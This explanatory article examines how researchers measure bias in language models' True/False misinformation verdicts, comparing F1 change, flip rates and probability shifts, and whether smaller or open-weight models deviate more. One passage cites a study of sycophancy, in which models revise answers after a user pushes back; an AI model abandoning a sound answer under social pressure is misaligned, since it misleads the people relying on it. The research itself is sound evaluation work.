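# Bias in misinformation judgements by language models: how it varies with size, open weights and model family

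## How is bias in a misinformation verdict measured?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Social media users ask chatbots whether claims they have read are true, and researchers build systems that flag misinformation by asking a model the same question thousands of times. The model's answer, True or False, is its verdict. The verdict should depend on the claim and any evidence that comes with it, but it often also depends on irrelevant details, such as the job of the person who posted the claim.

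*Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard test) of 22 models on financial misinformation, tested several models on the true claim that McDonald's and the K-pop band BTS had announced a joint meal for May 2021. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered True when the prompt contained only the task and the claim. Other prompts also told the model that it was a particular kind of person, such as a retail investor (someone who invests their own money) with a certain habit of mind. Qwen3-8B answered False as an investor who follows the crowd, judges prices by past highs, or already believes in the company, but still answered True as an overconfident or loss-averse investor. Across 15 such descriptions, which also covered professional investors and company owners, its verdict changed eight times. GPT-4.1, from the American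 company OpenAI, answered True every time.

Bias here means a change in a model's verdict caused by a cue. A cue is context that should not affect the truth of the claim, such as an investor's habits when the claim is that McDonald's announced a meal. The model's verdicts on the same claims without the cue are the baseline, and the size of the change from the baseline is the deviation. Liu and colleagues concluded that smaller models deviate more than larger or closed ones. Whether that holds depends partly on how one defines "smaller" and "closed", and partly on how one measures the deviation.

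### Size, weights and training

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, usually given in billions (B). Qwen3-8B has about eight billion. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model, such as GPT-4.1, is available only through its developer's service, and the developer usually keeps its size secret, so outsiders can only guess how large it is.

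A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training approach. The benchmark includes the 8B, 14B and 32B models from the Qwen3 family. Training has two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on example conversations and then on people's preferences between answers. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI each post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model into an assistant, so the two assistants have the same size and equally open weights, and differ only in post-training.

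### Bias is not inaccuracy

A model can misjudge many claims while showing little bias about who posted them. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to judge a social media post false when the poster has a lower-status job, using claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. When the prompt showed no poster, two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly labelled 68–70% of the true claims false. Yet switching the poster between lower- and higher-status jobs changed GPT-5.4 mini's share of False verdicts by only 0.36 percentage points on average.

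A model can also be mostly right but easily moved. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. Without the strings, Mistral-Large-3, from the French company Mistral, answered 74.9% of the questions in one multiple-choice set correctly. On the tenth of the questions where the strings did most harm, its accuracy fell by an average of 47.3 percentage points. The same distinction between accuracy and stability applies to misinformation verdicts, although these questions did not test them. Zhang and colleagues also warn against reading too much into stability when accuracy is very low. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed on a much harder exam, but it got only 3.8% of the questions right and so had few right answers to lose.

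For this reason, AlDahoul and Zaki separately report discernment, meaning how well a model distinguishes true claims from false ones. They measure it on prompts that don't mention a poster, so that the model's reaction to a poster cannot affect the score.

A reaction to context is not always bias. AlDahoul and Zaki also showed the models an account with two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and all seven commercial models in the study became more doubtful. A track record is arguably evidence about the next claim, whereas a job as a line cook is not, at least for a claim about slot machines. The researchers used the reaction to the track record to check that the models were reading the account details at all.

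### The change in F1

Liu and colleagues measure bias by how much a cue changes a model's score on a whole set of claims. Their main set has 144 claims, of which the fact-checking site Snopes rated 121 false and 23 true. A model that always answered False would be right 84% of the time, so plain accuracy is misleading. The benchmark instead computes F1, which runs from 0 to 1, separately for the TRUE and FALSE classes.

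For the TRUE class, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's True verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of the true claims that the model finds). It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either of them is low. In counts it comes to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of true claims found, $FP$ the number of false claims wrongly accepted, and $FN$ the number of true claims missed. False claims that the model correctly rejects do not enter the formula.

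Suppose a model correctly labels 10 of the 23 true claims True, misses the other 13, and wrongly labels 7 false claims True. Its F1 for the TRUE class is 20/40 = 0.50. These counts are consistent with a real baseline, Qwen3-14B in the mode where it writes out its reasoning first, which got 86.1% of the 144 claims right and had the same F1. If a cue flips two of the ten correct True labels to False, the model finds 8 true claims and misses 15, with the same 7 false claims still labelled True. F1 then drops to 16/38 = 0.42, a deviation of 0.08. The same two flips would lower F1 for the FALSE class only from 0.919 to 0.912.

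The benchmark defines the bias for one model and one cue as

$$\text{Bias} = \left|\,F_1(\text{with cue}) - F_1(\text{baseline})\,\right|$$

The vertical bars throw away the sign, so on its own this number cannot show whether the cue raised or lowered the score. Liu and colleagues handle this by reporting two averages. Write $d_k$ for the signed change in F1 in case $k$, where the $n$ cases may be different models or different cues. Then

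$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k \qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute value} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |d_k|$$

The mean change gives the direction of bias, and the mean absolute change gives its size. The mean can be zero even when the bias is sizeable, because positive and negative changes cancel. When Qwen2.5-72B, a larger and older Alibaba model, was given five descriptions of a professional investor, its F1 for the TRUE class changed by −0.067, +0.076, −0.027, +0.005 and +0.013. The mean of these changes is 0.000, and their mean absolute value is just under 0.04.

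The prompt with a description also told the model to take the scenario into account, an instruction that the baseline prompt lacked. The measured change therefore includes any effect of that instruction, as well as the effect of the description.

### The flip rate

A second approach skips the score and compares the verdicts claim by claim. The flip rate is the share of claims whose verdict changes when only the cue changes. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, a study that varied the gender in a speaker's job title, write it as

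$$FR(g,g') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{ig} \neq \hat{y}_{ig'}\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ig}$ is the verdict on statement $i$ with version $g$ of the cue, $N$ is the number of statements, and the bracket equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree. One of the statements, which fact-checkers rated false, was that President Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves. GPT-4.1 Mini rejected it when it came from a "Judge" or a "Female Judge" but accepted it when it came from a "Male Judge". This is one flip between the male and female versions and none between the neutral and female versions.

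To measure the direction of flips, Chalehchaleh and colleagues count those from True to False and those from False to True separately. They also compute a conditional flip rate, which divides the flips away from a verdict by the number of claims that first received it. In the worked example above, two flips out of 144 claims make a flip rate of 1.4%. But the model had first answered True only 17 times, 10 rightly and 7 wrongly, so the cue overturned 12% of its True verdicts.

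The flip rate counts changes in verdicts that can leave F1 the same. For example, a different cue applied to the same baseline might change 11 verdicts from True to False and 11 from False to True. If five of the changes in each direction are on true claims and six are on false claims, every count in the F1 formula stays the same, so F1 does not change even though 22 verdicts have flipped.

| | True claims found | True claims missed | False claims accepted | F1, TRUE class | Flip rate |
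|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 13 | 7 | 0.50 | – |
| Cue flips two found claims to False | 8 | 15 | 7 | 0.42 | 1.4% |
| Cue flips 11 verdicts each way | 10 | 13 | 7 | 0.50 | 15.3% |

The second cue changed eleven times as many verdicts as the first but left F1 unchanged, because the flips within one set of claims cancelled out. Taking the mean absolute change in F1 does not solve this, because it only prevents cancellation between models or between cues.

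Such cancellation happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked each exam question 20 times with the meaningless words and 20 times without them, then measured how the share of right answers to each question changed. For xAI's Grok 4.20, adding the words raised overall accuracy on the multiple-choice set by 0.1 points, but the average change on a single question, ignoring its sign and after a correction for chance, was 5.4 points. The gains and losses also fell on different questions for different models, with an average correlation between models of 0.00.

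A flip rate does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of models that revise an answer after a user pushes back. Some flips in the financial benchmark also correct an error. Qwen3-8B rejected a true claim that the US government had funded toilets in Africa, but accepted it once the prompt described a retail investor in the American market. This flip is still bias as defined above, because the investor is irrelevant to whether the claim is true, but it makes the model more accurate.

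Models also change some answers without any cue, because they produce text partly at random. To correct for this, Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with only the user's objection removed, then subtract the share of answers that change in this control from the share that change with the objection. The correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers in the control in some conditions.

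A model's flip rate depends on the cue and the field being tested. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) pooled 11 models making decisions in ten fields and found that demographic cues such as names flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, while cues of authority flipped 5.8%. In finance, demographic cues flipped 4.7% and authority cues 22.6% (95% interval 15.7% to 31.5%). Flip rates are therefore not comparable between models tested with different cues or in different fields.

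### The shift in probability

Both F1 and the flip rate start from finished verdicts. Before a model writes a word, however, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and those probabilities hold more information than the verdict does. AlDahoul and Zaki read off the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the point where the answer begins, and compute

$$p = \frac{P(\text{False})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

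The verdict is False if $p$ is above 0.5, the decision threshold. The flip rate includes only changes in $p$ that cross this threshold, whatever their size. It therefore includes a cue that raises $p$ from 0.49 to 0.51 but omits one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.45, which is a much larger change.

AlDahoul and Zaki express the shift in probit units, which means that they first pass each probability through the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, $\Phi^{-1}$:

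$$\text{shift} = \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower-status job}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{higher-status job}})$$

A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability of misinformation when the poster has lower status. The probit transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is 0.27 probit units, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is only 0.025. Near the middle, 0.01 probit units equals about 0.4 percentage points.

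They also compared prompts with the same instructions and nearly the same length, whereas the financial benchmark compared a prompt containing a cue with one that had none. They wrote four versions of the same invented poster that differ only in the job, for instance a line cook and an accountant. This design let them detect an effect of less than one percentage point in OLMo-2 32B, an open-weight model, even though only about 2% of the paired posters received different verdicts.

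Shifts below the threshold are common in other settings too. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested 13 models that take both images and text. When a cue left a model's answer unchanged, the probability of that answer still moved by 4.56% to 11.55% on average, depending on the type of cue.

The drawback is that this method needs access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can read them in an open-weight model, but six of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested did not return them, so the researchers asked those six for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). The model writes this rating, so it is not the same quantity as $p$, but it can still show differences that a one-word verdict misses. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave higher ratings when the poster had two earlier false posts, while their True or False verdicts barely changed.

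## How much of the difference comes from the measurement?

The claim that smaller models deviate more is based mainly on results for the TRUE class. Liu and colleagues tested the 144 claims in English and in three translations. In English, they gave every model 30 descriptions of an investor or a company owner. The published changes in TRUE-class F1 have a mean absolute value of 0.07 for the six closed models, 0.15 for Qwen3-8B, 0.24 for Qwen3-14B and 0.10 for Qwen3-32B. But an F1 score can also change because the set of claims is small, the baseline is unusually low, or the model stops giving answers that a program can read.

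### Twenty-three true claims

The English set has only 23 true claims, so a few verdicts can change the TRUE-class F1 score substantially. GPT-4.1's baseline of 0.681 corresponds to 16 true claims correctly identified, 7 missed and 8 false claims accepted as true. If a cue makes it miss two more true claims, F1 falls to 28/45 = 0.622. Those two changed verdicts produce a deviation of 0.06, close to the average for the closed models.

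Chance plays a part even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's text, to zero. The 23 claims are a sample of the true financial claims they could have used, and another 23 would include different borderline cases. Suppose that a cue flips GPT-4.1's verdicts on four of the true claims, with each flip equally likely to correct a verdict or make it wrong. The gains and losses cancel in 6 cases out of 16, leave a net change of two claims in 8, and leave a net change of four in the other 2. The average change in F1 is close to zero, but the average absolute change is 0.042, which matches GPT-4.1's actual deviation averaged over the 30 descriptions. A deviation of this size is therefore no evidence that the cue raises or lowers the score, though GPT-4.1 may still be biased, since four flips in 23 claims would be a real reaction to the cue.

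In general, if the true change is zero and the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected absolute change is

$$E|d| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Averaging over more cues does not reduce this to zero, because absolute values cannot cancel. Even when there is a true change, noise never lowers the expected absolute value.

The problem is worse for models that rarely answer True. For the 23 true claims, the F1 formula is the same as

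$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{23 + T}$$

where $T$ is the total number of True verdicts, right or wrong. When $T$ is small, each verdict counts for more. Qwen3-8B's baseline of 0.194 corresponds to just three true claims found and five false ones accepted, so $T$ is 8. Losing one true claim lowers its score by 0.06. The same loss lowers GPT-4.1's score by 0.03, because its $T$ is 24. An identical reaction to a cue would therefore look about twice as large in the smaller model.

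However, noise cannot explain the largest deviations. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-14B correctly identified ten true claims at baseline and none when the prompt described a retail investor who follows friends into investments. If changes in its verdicts were equally likely in both directions, the chance of all ten going the same way would be 1 in 512.

A bootstrap would put error bars on the comparison between models. It imitates drawing a new set of claims by resampling the existing ones:

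1. Draw 23 true and 121 false claims at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some claims appear twice and others not at all.
2. Carry over every model's verdicts on each drawn claim, both with and without the cue. Using the same draw for all models matters because a claim that is hard for one model is often hard for another.
3. Recompute the F1 scores, each model's average deviation, and the gap between the smaller and larger models.
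4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.

This calculation needs the individual verdicts, not just the published averages. It also doesn't correct the inflation of the absolute values. One can estimate that inflation by swapping each claim's baseline and cue verdicts with probability one half. The swaps remove any consistent effect of the cue, so the average deviation that remains comes from noise.

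### Low baselines and constant answers

A score cannot fall below zero, so it can drop by no more than its starting value. Qwen3-8B's TRUE-class score starts at 0.194, and Qwen3-14B's starts at 0.500 in reasoning mode. Qwen3-8B gave no correct True verdicts under five of the six descriptions of herding, the tendency to follow the crowd. Qwen3-14B's score also fell to zero, but the benchmark records a deviation of 0.500 for it and only 0.194 for Qwen3-8B.

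This floor works against the reported finding, because it hides bias in the models with the lowest baselines. It may partly explain why Qwen3-8B deviates less than Qwen3-14B, but it can't be the whole explanation. In reasoning mode the two models have similar baselines (0.455 and 0.500), yet the 14B model deviates by 0.39 on average and the 8B model by 0.17.

A low baseline also leaves more room to improve. When the prompt described a retail investor who hates losses, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.194 to 0.524, its largest change under any of the 30 descriptions. This improvement adds to the deviation just as a loss of accuracy would.

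The imbalance between the classes also means that answering False to every claim would be 84.0% accurate. At baseline, 11 of the 22 models were less accurate than that, including Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Large and Google's closed model Gemini 2.0 Flash (81.9%). Answering False every time would earn an F1 of 242/265 = 0.913 for the FALSE class, which is higher than 12 of the models scored at baseline. It is also above 0.85, and Liu and colleagues take scores above that level as a sign that models detect false claims reliably.

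For the same reason, a small deviation in the FALSE class is weak evidence that a model's judgements are stable. With the investor who follows friends, Qwen3-8B accepted only one of the 144 claims, and that one was false. Its TRUE-class score therefore fell to zero, but its FALSE-class score rose by 0.006.

### Answers that are neither True nor False

The published scores also suggest that some models often gave no usable verdict. The benchmark reports each model's macro-F1, which is normally the unweighted mean of the scores for each label, as in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.f1_score*, part of a public library of evaluation metrics. With two labels, it should equal the sum of the two class scores divided by two. For nine of the 22 models, including five of the six from Mistral, it equals the sum divided by three, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it equals the sum divided by four.

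The likely reason is that the scoring program treated unusable answers as an extra label, whose F1 is zero because no claim carries that label. This is an inference, and confirming it would require checking the project's code. The accuracy figures fit it well, though, and can be used to estimate how many answers were unusable. Mistral-Small, a 24B model, got 69 of the 144 claims right. Its class scores fit 8 True verdicts (3 of them right) and 75 False verdicts (66 of them right), which leaves 61 answers that were neither.

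| Model | F1, TRUE | F1, FALSE | Macro-F1 | Sum of class scores ÷ macro-F1 | Implied unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.681 | 0.938 | 0.809 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral-NEMO | 0.500 | 0.910 | 0.705 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.194 | 0.673 | 0.289 | 3 | 61 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.412 | 0.828 | 0.413 | 3 | 39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.605 | 0.872 | 0.492 | 3 | 18 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.222 | 0.932 | 0.385 | 3 | 10 |
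| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.627 | 0.891 | 0.380 | 4 | 8 |

An unusable answer lowers F1 as a wrong verdict does, so a cue that makes a model answer in the expected format more often can raise its score without changing how it judges the claims. When a further set of prompts, separate from the 30 descriptions, described a retail investor in one of six markets, Mistral-Small's FALSE-class score rose from 0.673 to between 0.90 and 0.93. If all 61 unusable answers had become False and no other answer had changed, the score would have risen to 0.903, so better formatting could account for most of the rise. The TRUE-class score also rose, so the cues may have changed some verdicts too, or the model may have given usable answers to some of the 11 true claims that had lacked one.

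A different prompt seems to avoid the problem. AlDahoul and Zaki also tested Mistral Small 24B, but showed it four worked examples and asked for a one-word answer. The model put at least 97% of its probability on the words True and False. The benchmark's template asked models whether the claim was true or false, without giving worked examples or requesting a one-word answer.

These cases have a large effect on the averages. The descriptions of retail investors in the six markets changed the FALSE-class score by an average of 0.032 across all 22 models, but by 0.015 without Mistral-Small and Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral-8x7B's score fell under these cues, which could mean that it accepted more false claims or gave even more unusable answers. It is impossible to tell which from the class scores without the model's accuracy under each cue.

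### One baseline for every cue

The benchmark compares each model's results under every cue with that model's single English baseline. If a model responds unusually to the baseline prompt, that response affects all of its deviations. Qwen3-8B's TRUE-class score rose under all six descriptions of a retail investor in a particular market, by between 0.139 and 0.406. GPT-4.1's score rose under three and fell under three.

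Measuring each market's score against the model's average over the six markets, instead of against the baseline, removes this shared shift. The calculation below uses the published TRUE-class changes for retail investors.

| Model | Average deviation from the baseline | Average distance from the six-market mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.245 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.214 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.053 | 0.055 |
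| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.321 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 0.038 | 0.033 |

Without reasoning, changing the market shifts the judgements of all four models by about the same amount, so the large gap between the two smaller Qwen3 models and the other two disappears. A gap remains in reasoning mode, though it is much narrower for the 14B model.

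The shared shift may still be bias. Perhaps any description of an investor, whatever the market, makes Qwen3-14B more likely to judge content to be misinformation. But the shift may also come from the extra instruction that accompanied every description. Testing a description of someone with no connection to finance, with the same instruction, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Checks from an October 2026 audit

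AlDahoul and Zaki met several of these problems in their study of posters' jobs. They compared models before and after post-training, but their checks apply equally well to a comparison of small and large models. They interpreted a model's results only if it passed three tests:

- **Valid answers.** The model had to put at least half of its probability on the words True and False. For the commercial models, at least 90% of the requests for a verdict had to produce a one-word answer.
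- **Discernment.** The model's probability of False had to be at least 0.5 probit units higher, on average, for false claims than for true ones.
- **A positive control.** The 95% interval for the model's reaction to a poster's two earlier false posts, a cue that should matter, had to lie entirely above zero.

Five of the 11 combinations of model family and size failed at least one test. OLMo-2 1B and Tülu-3 8B could not separate true claims from false ones well enough, and OLMo-2 13B failed the positive control. Gemma 3 27B also failed the positive control when the poster's details appeared as a profile card. After post-training, Olmo-3.1 32B put no more than 3% of its probability on the answer words. Three of the four models with fewer than 15 billion parameters failed, compared with two of the seven larger ones. Eleven models are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that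 in a comparison without such tests, unreliable measurements would be more common among smaller models.

If the estimates of unusable answers are right, Mistral-Small (about 58% usable), Mixtral-8x7B (about 73%) and Mistral-Large (about 88%) would all fail the 90% rule on the financial claims. Qwen3-8B gave usable answers throughout, but its discernment looks doubtful because at baseline it accepted 13% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones.

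The positive control also helps distinguish a stable model from an insensitive measurement. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, failed it on one-word verdicts, so a small deviation in those verdicts would be weak evidence that the models had ignored a cue. The investor descriptions in the financial benchmark contain no comparable relevant information, so a closed model's low deviation there could mean either that the model is stable or that the measurement is insensitive.

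#### Reactions to a favourite colour

Models also react to details that clearly have no bearing on a claim. AlDahoul and Zaki gave the invented people posting the claims a favourite colour, star sign, season and pet. Post-training changed the models' reaction to the colour by up to 0.029 probit units, as much as the changes they found for jobs. Without this comparison, they could have mistaken an ordinary side effect of training for a change in social bias.

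They divided the levels of these four details into groups of two against two, which gave 12 meaningless comparisons, and calculated how much post-training changed each one. They then estimated the size of this drift as

$$\sigma_{\text{drift}}^2 = \max\left(0,\ \overline{\Delta_{\text{split}}^2} - \overline{SE_{\text{split}}^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{split}}$ is the change for one meaningless comparison, $SE_{\text{split}}$ is its standard error, and the bars mark averages over the 12. Subtracting the squared standard errors removes the part of the variation that sampling noise would produce alone. The benchmark's mean absolute change has no such correction. A change $\Delta$ in the reaction to jobs counted only if it stayed above zero after an allowance for both kinds of variation:

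$$\Delta - 1.96\sqrt{SE^2 + \sigma_{\text{drift}}^2} > 0$$

The equivalent check when comparing sizes would be to give every model meaningless descriptions of people. If a small model's score moves as much for someone who likes green as for someone who follows the crowd, its deviation reflects general instability rather than a particular bias about investors.

#### Why rescaling does not solve the problem

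It is tempting to correct for different baselines by dividing or multiplying. AlDahoul and Zaki warn against relying on this, because one such correction misled them. Post-training usually improves discernment, and they wanted to know whether bias had changed by more than this improvement would predict. They therefore multiplied the gap before training by the ratio of the two discernment scores, $s$, and subtracted the result from the gap after training:

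$$\text{gap}_{\text{final}} - s\cdot\text{gap}_{\text{base}} = (\text{gap}_{\text{final}} - \text{gap}_{\text{base}}) - (s-1)\,\text{gap}_{\text{base}}$$

The last term can create an apparent effect when the gap has not changed. For one 7B model, $s$ was about 2.5 and the raw change was only +0.011, but the rescaled change was +0.069. A gap of about −0.04 before training could produce that difference. The raw change on new claims was −0.007, which did not support the apparent effect. In another case, rescaling made training appear to have removed a bias about posters' origins when the raw bias had grown. The researchers recommend reporting the raw change first and using rescaled versions only to see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

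Dividing the financial benchmark's deviations by each model's baseline would cause a similar problem. Losing one true claim would count as 31% of Qwen3-8B's score but only 4% of GPT-4.1's. This would correct for the floor but exaggerate the small model's noise even more.

### How to compare model sizes

A sound comparison would use models of several sizes from one family, with the same post-training and numerical precision, so that little besides size differs. It would also use far more true claims. If a cue flips a model's judgement of about one true claim in six, equally often in each direction, the share of true claims judged true varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with 23 claims and about 2 points with 400. Liu and colleagues had 502 financial claims in English before they narrowed the set to 144 of worldwide interest, so part of the material for a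 larger test already exists.

The comparison would then follow these steps:

1. Fix the measures, the exclusion rules and the main comparison before collecting any results.
2. Use prompts that differ only in the cue, and ask for a one-word answer. Include meaningless descriptions with the same instruction and about the same length, along with a cue that should change the model's judgement.
3. Count unusable answers separately. Treat a model that fails the checks for valid answers, discernment or the positive control as unmeasured, and report how many models of each size fail.
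4. Report flips from True to False and from False to True, with true and false claims kept apart. Add the shift in probability for models that make it available. F1 can still show the effect on accuracy.
5. Compare the reaction to each investor with the reaction to the meaningless descriptions, in raw units.
6. Bootstrap over claims and give an interval for the difference between sizes. Separate intervals for each model do not answer that question.
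7. Repeat the main comparison on new claims, and in at least one other model family.

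## Do smaller models deviate more in other tests?

In tests outside finance, the smallest models are often the least stable, but bias rarely falls steadily as models grow, and with some cues it does not fall at all. The results also depend heavily on whether a study separates a consistent reaction to the cue from random variation in the answers.

### The gender of a speaker

The closest parallel to the financial benchmark is the study of job titles by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, in which models also judged fact-checked claims True or False. The researchers took statements from LIAR, a public collection of claims that PolitiFact rated over a decade, and wrote a neutral, a male and a female version of each speaker's job title, such as "Congress Member", "Congressman" and "Congresswoman". They dropped statements that revealed the speaker's gender in some other way. Of the 8,243 that remained,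 4,805 were true, so chance has far less effect here than with the 23 true claims in the financial set. Six models judged every statement with each of the three titles, in five runs with different random seeds.

A statement counts as inconsistent if the three titles do not all receive the same verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, an inconsistent statement always has one odd verdict out, which differs from both of the others. The share of inconsistent statements is therefore half the sum of the three pairwise flip rates:

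$$\text{inconsistent share} = \frac{FR(n,m) + FR(n,f) + FR(m,f)}{2}$$

Here $n$, $m$ and $f$ stand for the neutral, male and female titles. For Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, the pairwise flip rates are between 14.2% and 14.6%, which gives an inconsistent share of about 21.6%.

| Model | Inconsistent statements | Extra False verdicts for male titles, compared with female ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 35.1% | +2.2 points |
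| Llama-3.1 8B | between 9.8% and 35.1% | +2.3 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | between 9.8% and 35.1% | +2.3 points |
| Phi-4 14B | about 21.6% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen-3 14B | 9.8% | −0.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (size undisclosed) | 13.9% | +0.3 points |

The smallest model was the least stable, and Qwen-3 14B was the most stable. But the other 14B model, Phi-4, changed its verdict on more than twice as many statements as Qwen-3 14B, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

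The last column shows the direction of bias. The 3B, 8B and 12B models all labelled about two more statements in a hundred False when the speaker was a man, while the two 14B models labelled slightly fewer False. The difference for GPT-4.1 Mini was not statistically significant. Llama-3.2 3B was by far the most erratic model, but its bias against men was no larger than the 12B model's. The 12B and 14B models are nearly the same size, so the change of direction between them probably has more to do with training than with size.

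Some of the flips would have happened without any change of title. The researchers used each model's recommended settings, which normally include some randomness, and did not report a control in which the same title appears twice. But their effect sizes can be used to estimate roughly how much of the instability is random.

Suppose that in each run a statement scores +1 if only the male title receives a False verdict, −1 if only the female title does, and 0 if the two verdicts agree. Across statements, the variance of this score roughly equals the flip rate, which is 0.236 for Llama-3.2 3B. Now average each statement's score over the five runs. If the same statements flip in the same direction every time, the variance stays at 0.236. If the flips are random, the variance falls to a fifth of that, or 0.047. The effect size in the study, Cohen's $d$, is the average difference divided by its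 standard deviation, so for this model

$$\text{variance} = \left(\frac{\text{average difference}}{d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.022}{0.098}\right)^2 \approx 0.050$$

| Model | Variance if flips are random | Variance if flips are consistent | Variance implied by the effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.047 | 0.236 | 0.050 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.029 | 0.144 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.038 |

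On this estimate, nearly all of Llama-3.2 3B's flips between male and female titles are random, whereas Qwen-3 14B flips less often but more consistently. The estimate uses rounded figures and assumes that the researchers computed $d$ from each statement's average over the five runs, as their description suggests. If the estimate is right, most of the gap between the two models comes from randomness in their answers, and the larger model may even react more consistently to gender.

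True statements were more sensitive than false ones in five of the six models, by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points. The largest deviations in the financial benchmark were also in the TRUE class.

### False evidence

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models of different sizes within three families. Its benchmark, MisBench, contains about ten million passages, most of them false. To make a false passage, the researchers took a fact from Wikidata, a public database, changed a detail, and had Llama-3-70B write a text supporting the altered version. They then asked each model whether the passage was misinformation. This test shows whether larger models are harder to mislead, but a false passage is not a cue in the sense used so far, because its content bears on whether the claim is true.

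The researchers also checked whether each model knew the original fact by asking about it without any passage. The table gives the share of false passages that models detected when the passage contradicted a single simple fact.

| Family | Size | Detected when the model knew the fact | Detected when it did not | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B | 19% | 17% | 2 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 75% | 65% | 10 |
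| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 73% | 67% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 14% | 9% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 69% | 59% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 57% | 44% | 13 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 37% | 33% | 4 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 56% | 51% | 5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 43% | 32% | 11 |

Peng and colleagues report that larger models generally detect misinformation better, but only Llama 3 fits this trend well here. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3B model detected more of these passages than the 72B model, and five times as many as the 7B model. The score counts only false passages, so a model that calls everything misinformation would get 100%. Qwen2.5-3B may simply answer "yes" more often, whether a passage is true or false. Without the rate of false alarms on true passages, the score cannot show whether a model distinguishes true from false or only leans towards one answer.

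The differences in the last column follow model size more closely. Knowledge of the fact helped the largest model in each family by 10 to 13 points, but the smallest by only 2 to 6. Larger models therefore seem to make more use of their knowledge, even where they detect fewer false passages overall.

Changing the test procedure affected detection more than most changes in model size did. In one experiment, the model received a Wikipedia description of the passage's subject, wrote its own passage from it, and then judged which of the two passages was more likely to be misinformation. Gemma 2 2B's detection rate rose from 35% to 83% and Gemma 2 9B's from 54% to 67%, so the smaller model did better. The description alone raised the 2B model's rate only to 40% and left the 9B model's unchanged, so most of the gain came from comparing two passages instead of judging one.

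Peng and colleagues also tested whether a false passage could make a model abandon a correct answer. They chose multiple-choice questions that the model had already answered correctly, added the passage, and asked again. They measured resistance as

$$M_R = \frac{R_c}{R_c + R_m}$$

where $R_c$ is the share of answers that stayed correct and $R_m$ the share that followed the passage. The ratio was below 20% for every model, and for two of the three kinds of false passage it had no clear relation to size. When the researchers supplied a correct passage alongside the false one, however, models generally preferred the correct one, and this preference grew with size. The larger models were better at choosing between conflicting sources, but not reliably better at rejecting a single false one.

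### Popular falsehoods

In 2021, by contrast, larger models appeared to be less truthful than smaller ones. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, an open-weight family similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

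This pattern, in which larger models do worse, is called inverse scaling. Lin and colleagues argued that larger models learn their training text better, including the common misconceptions in it. They also asked the models ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure. Larger models did better on these, so awkward phrasing was unlikely to be the main cause of the pattern.

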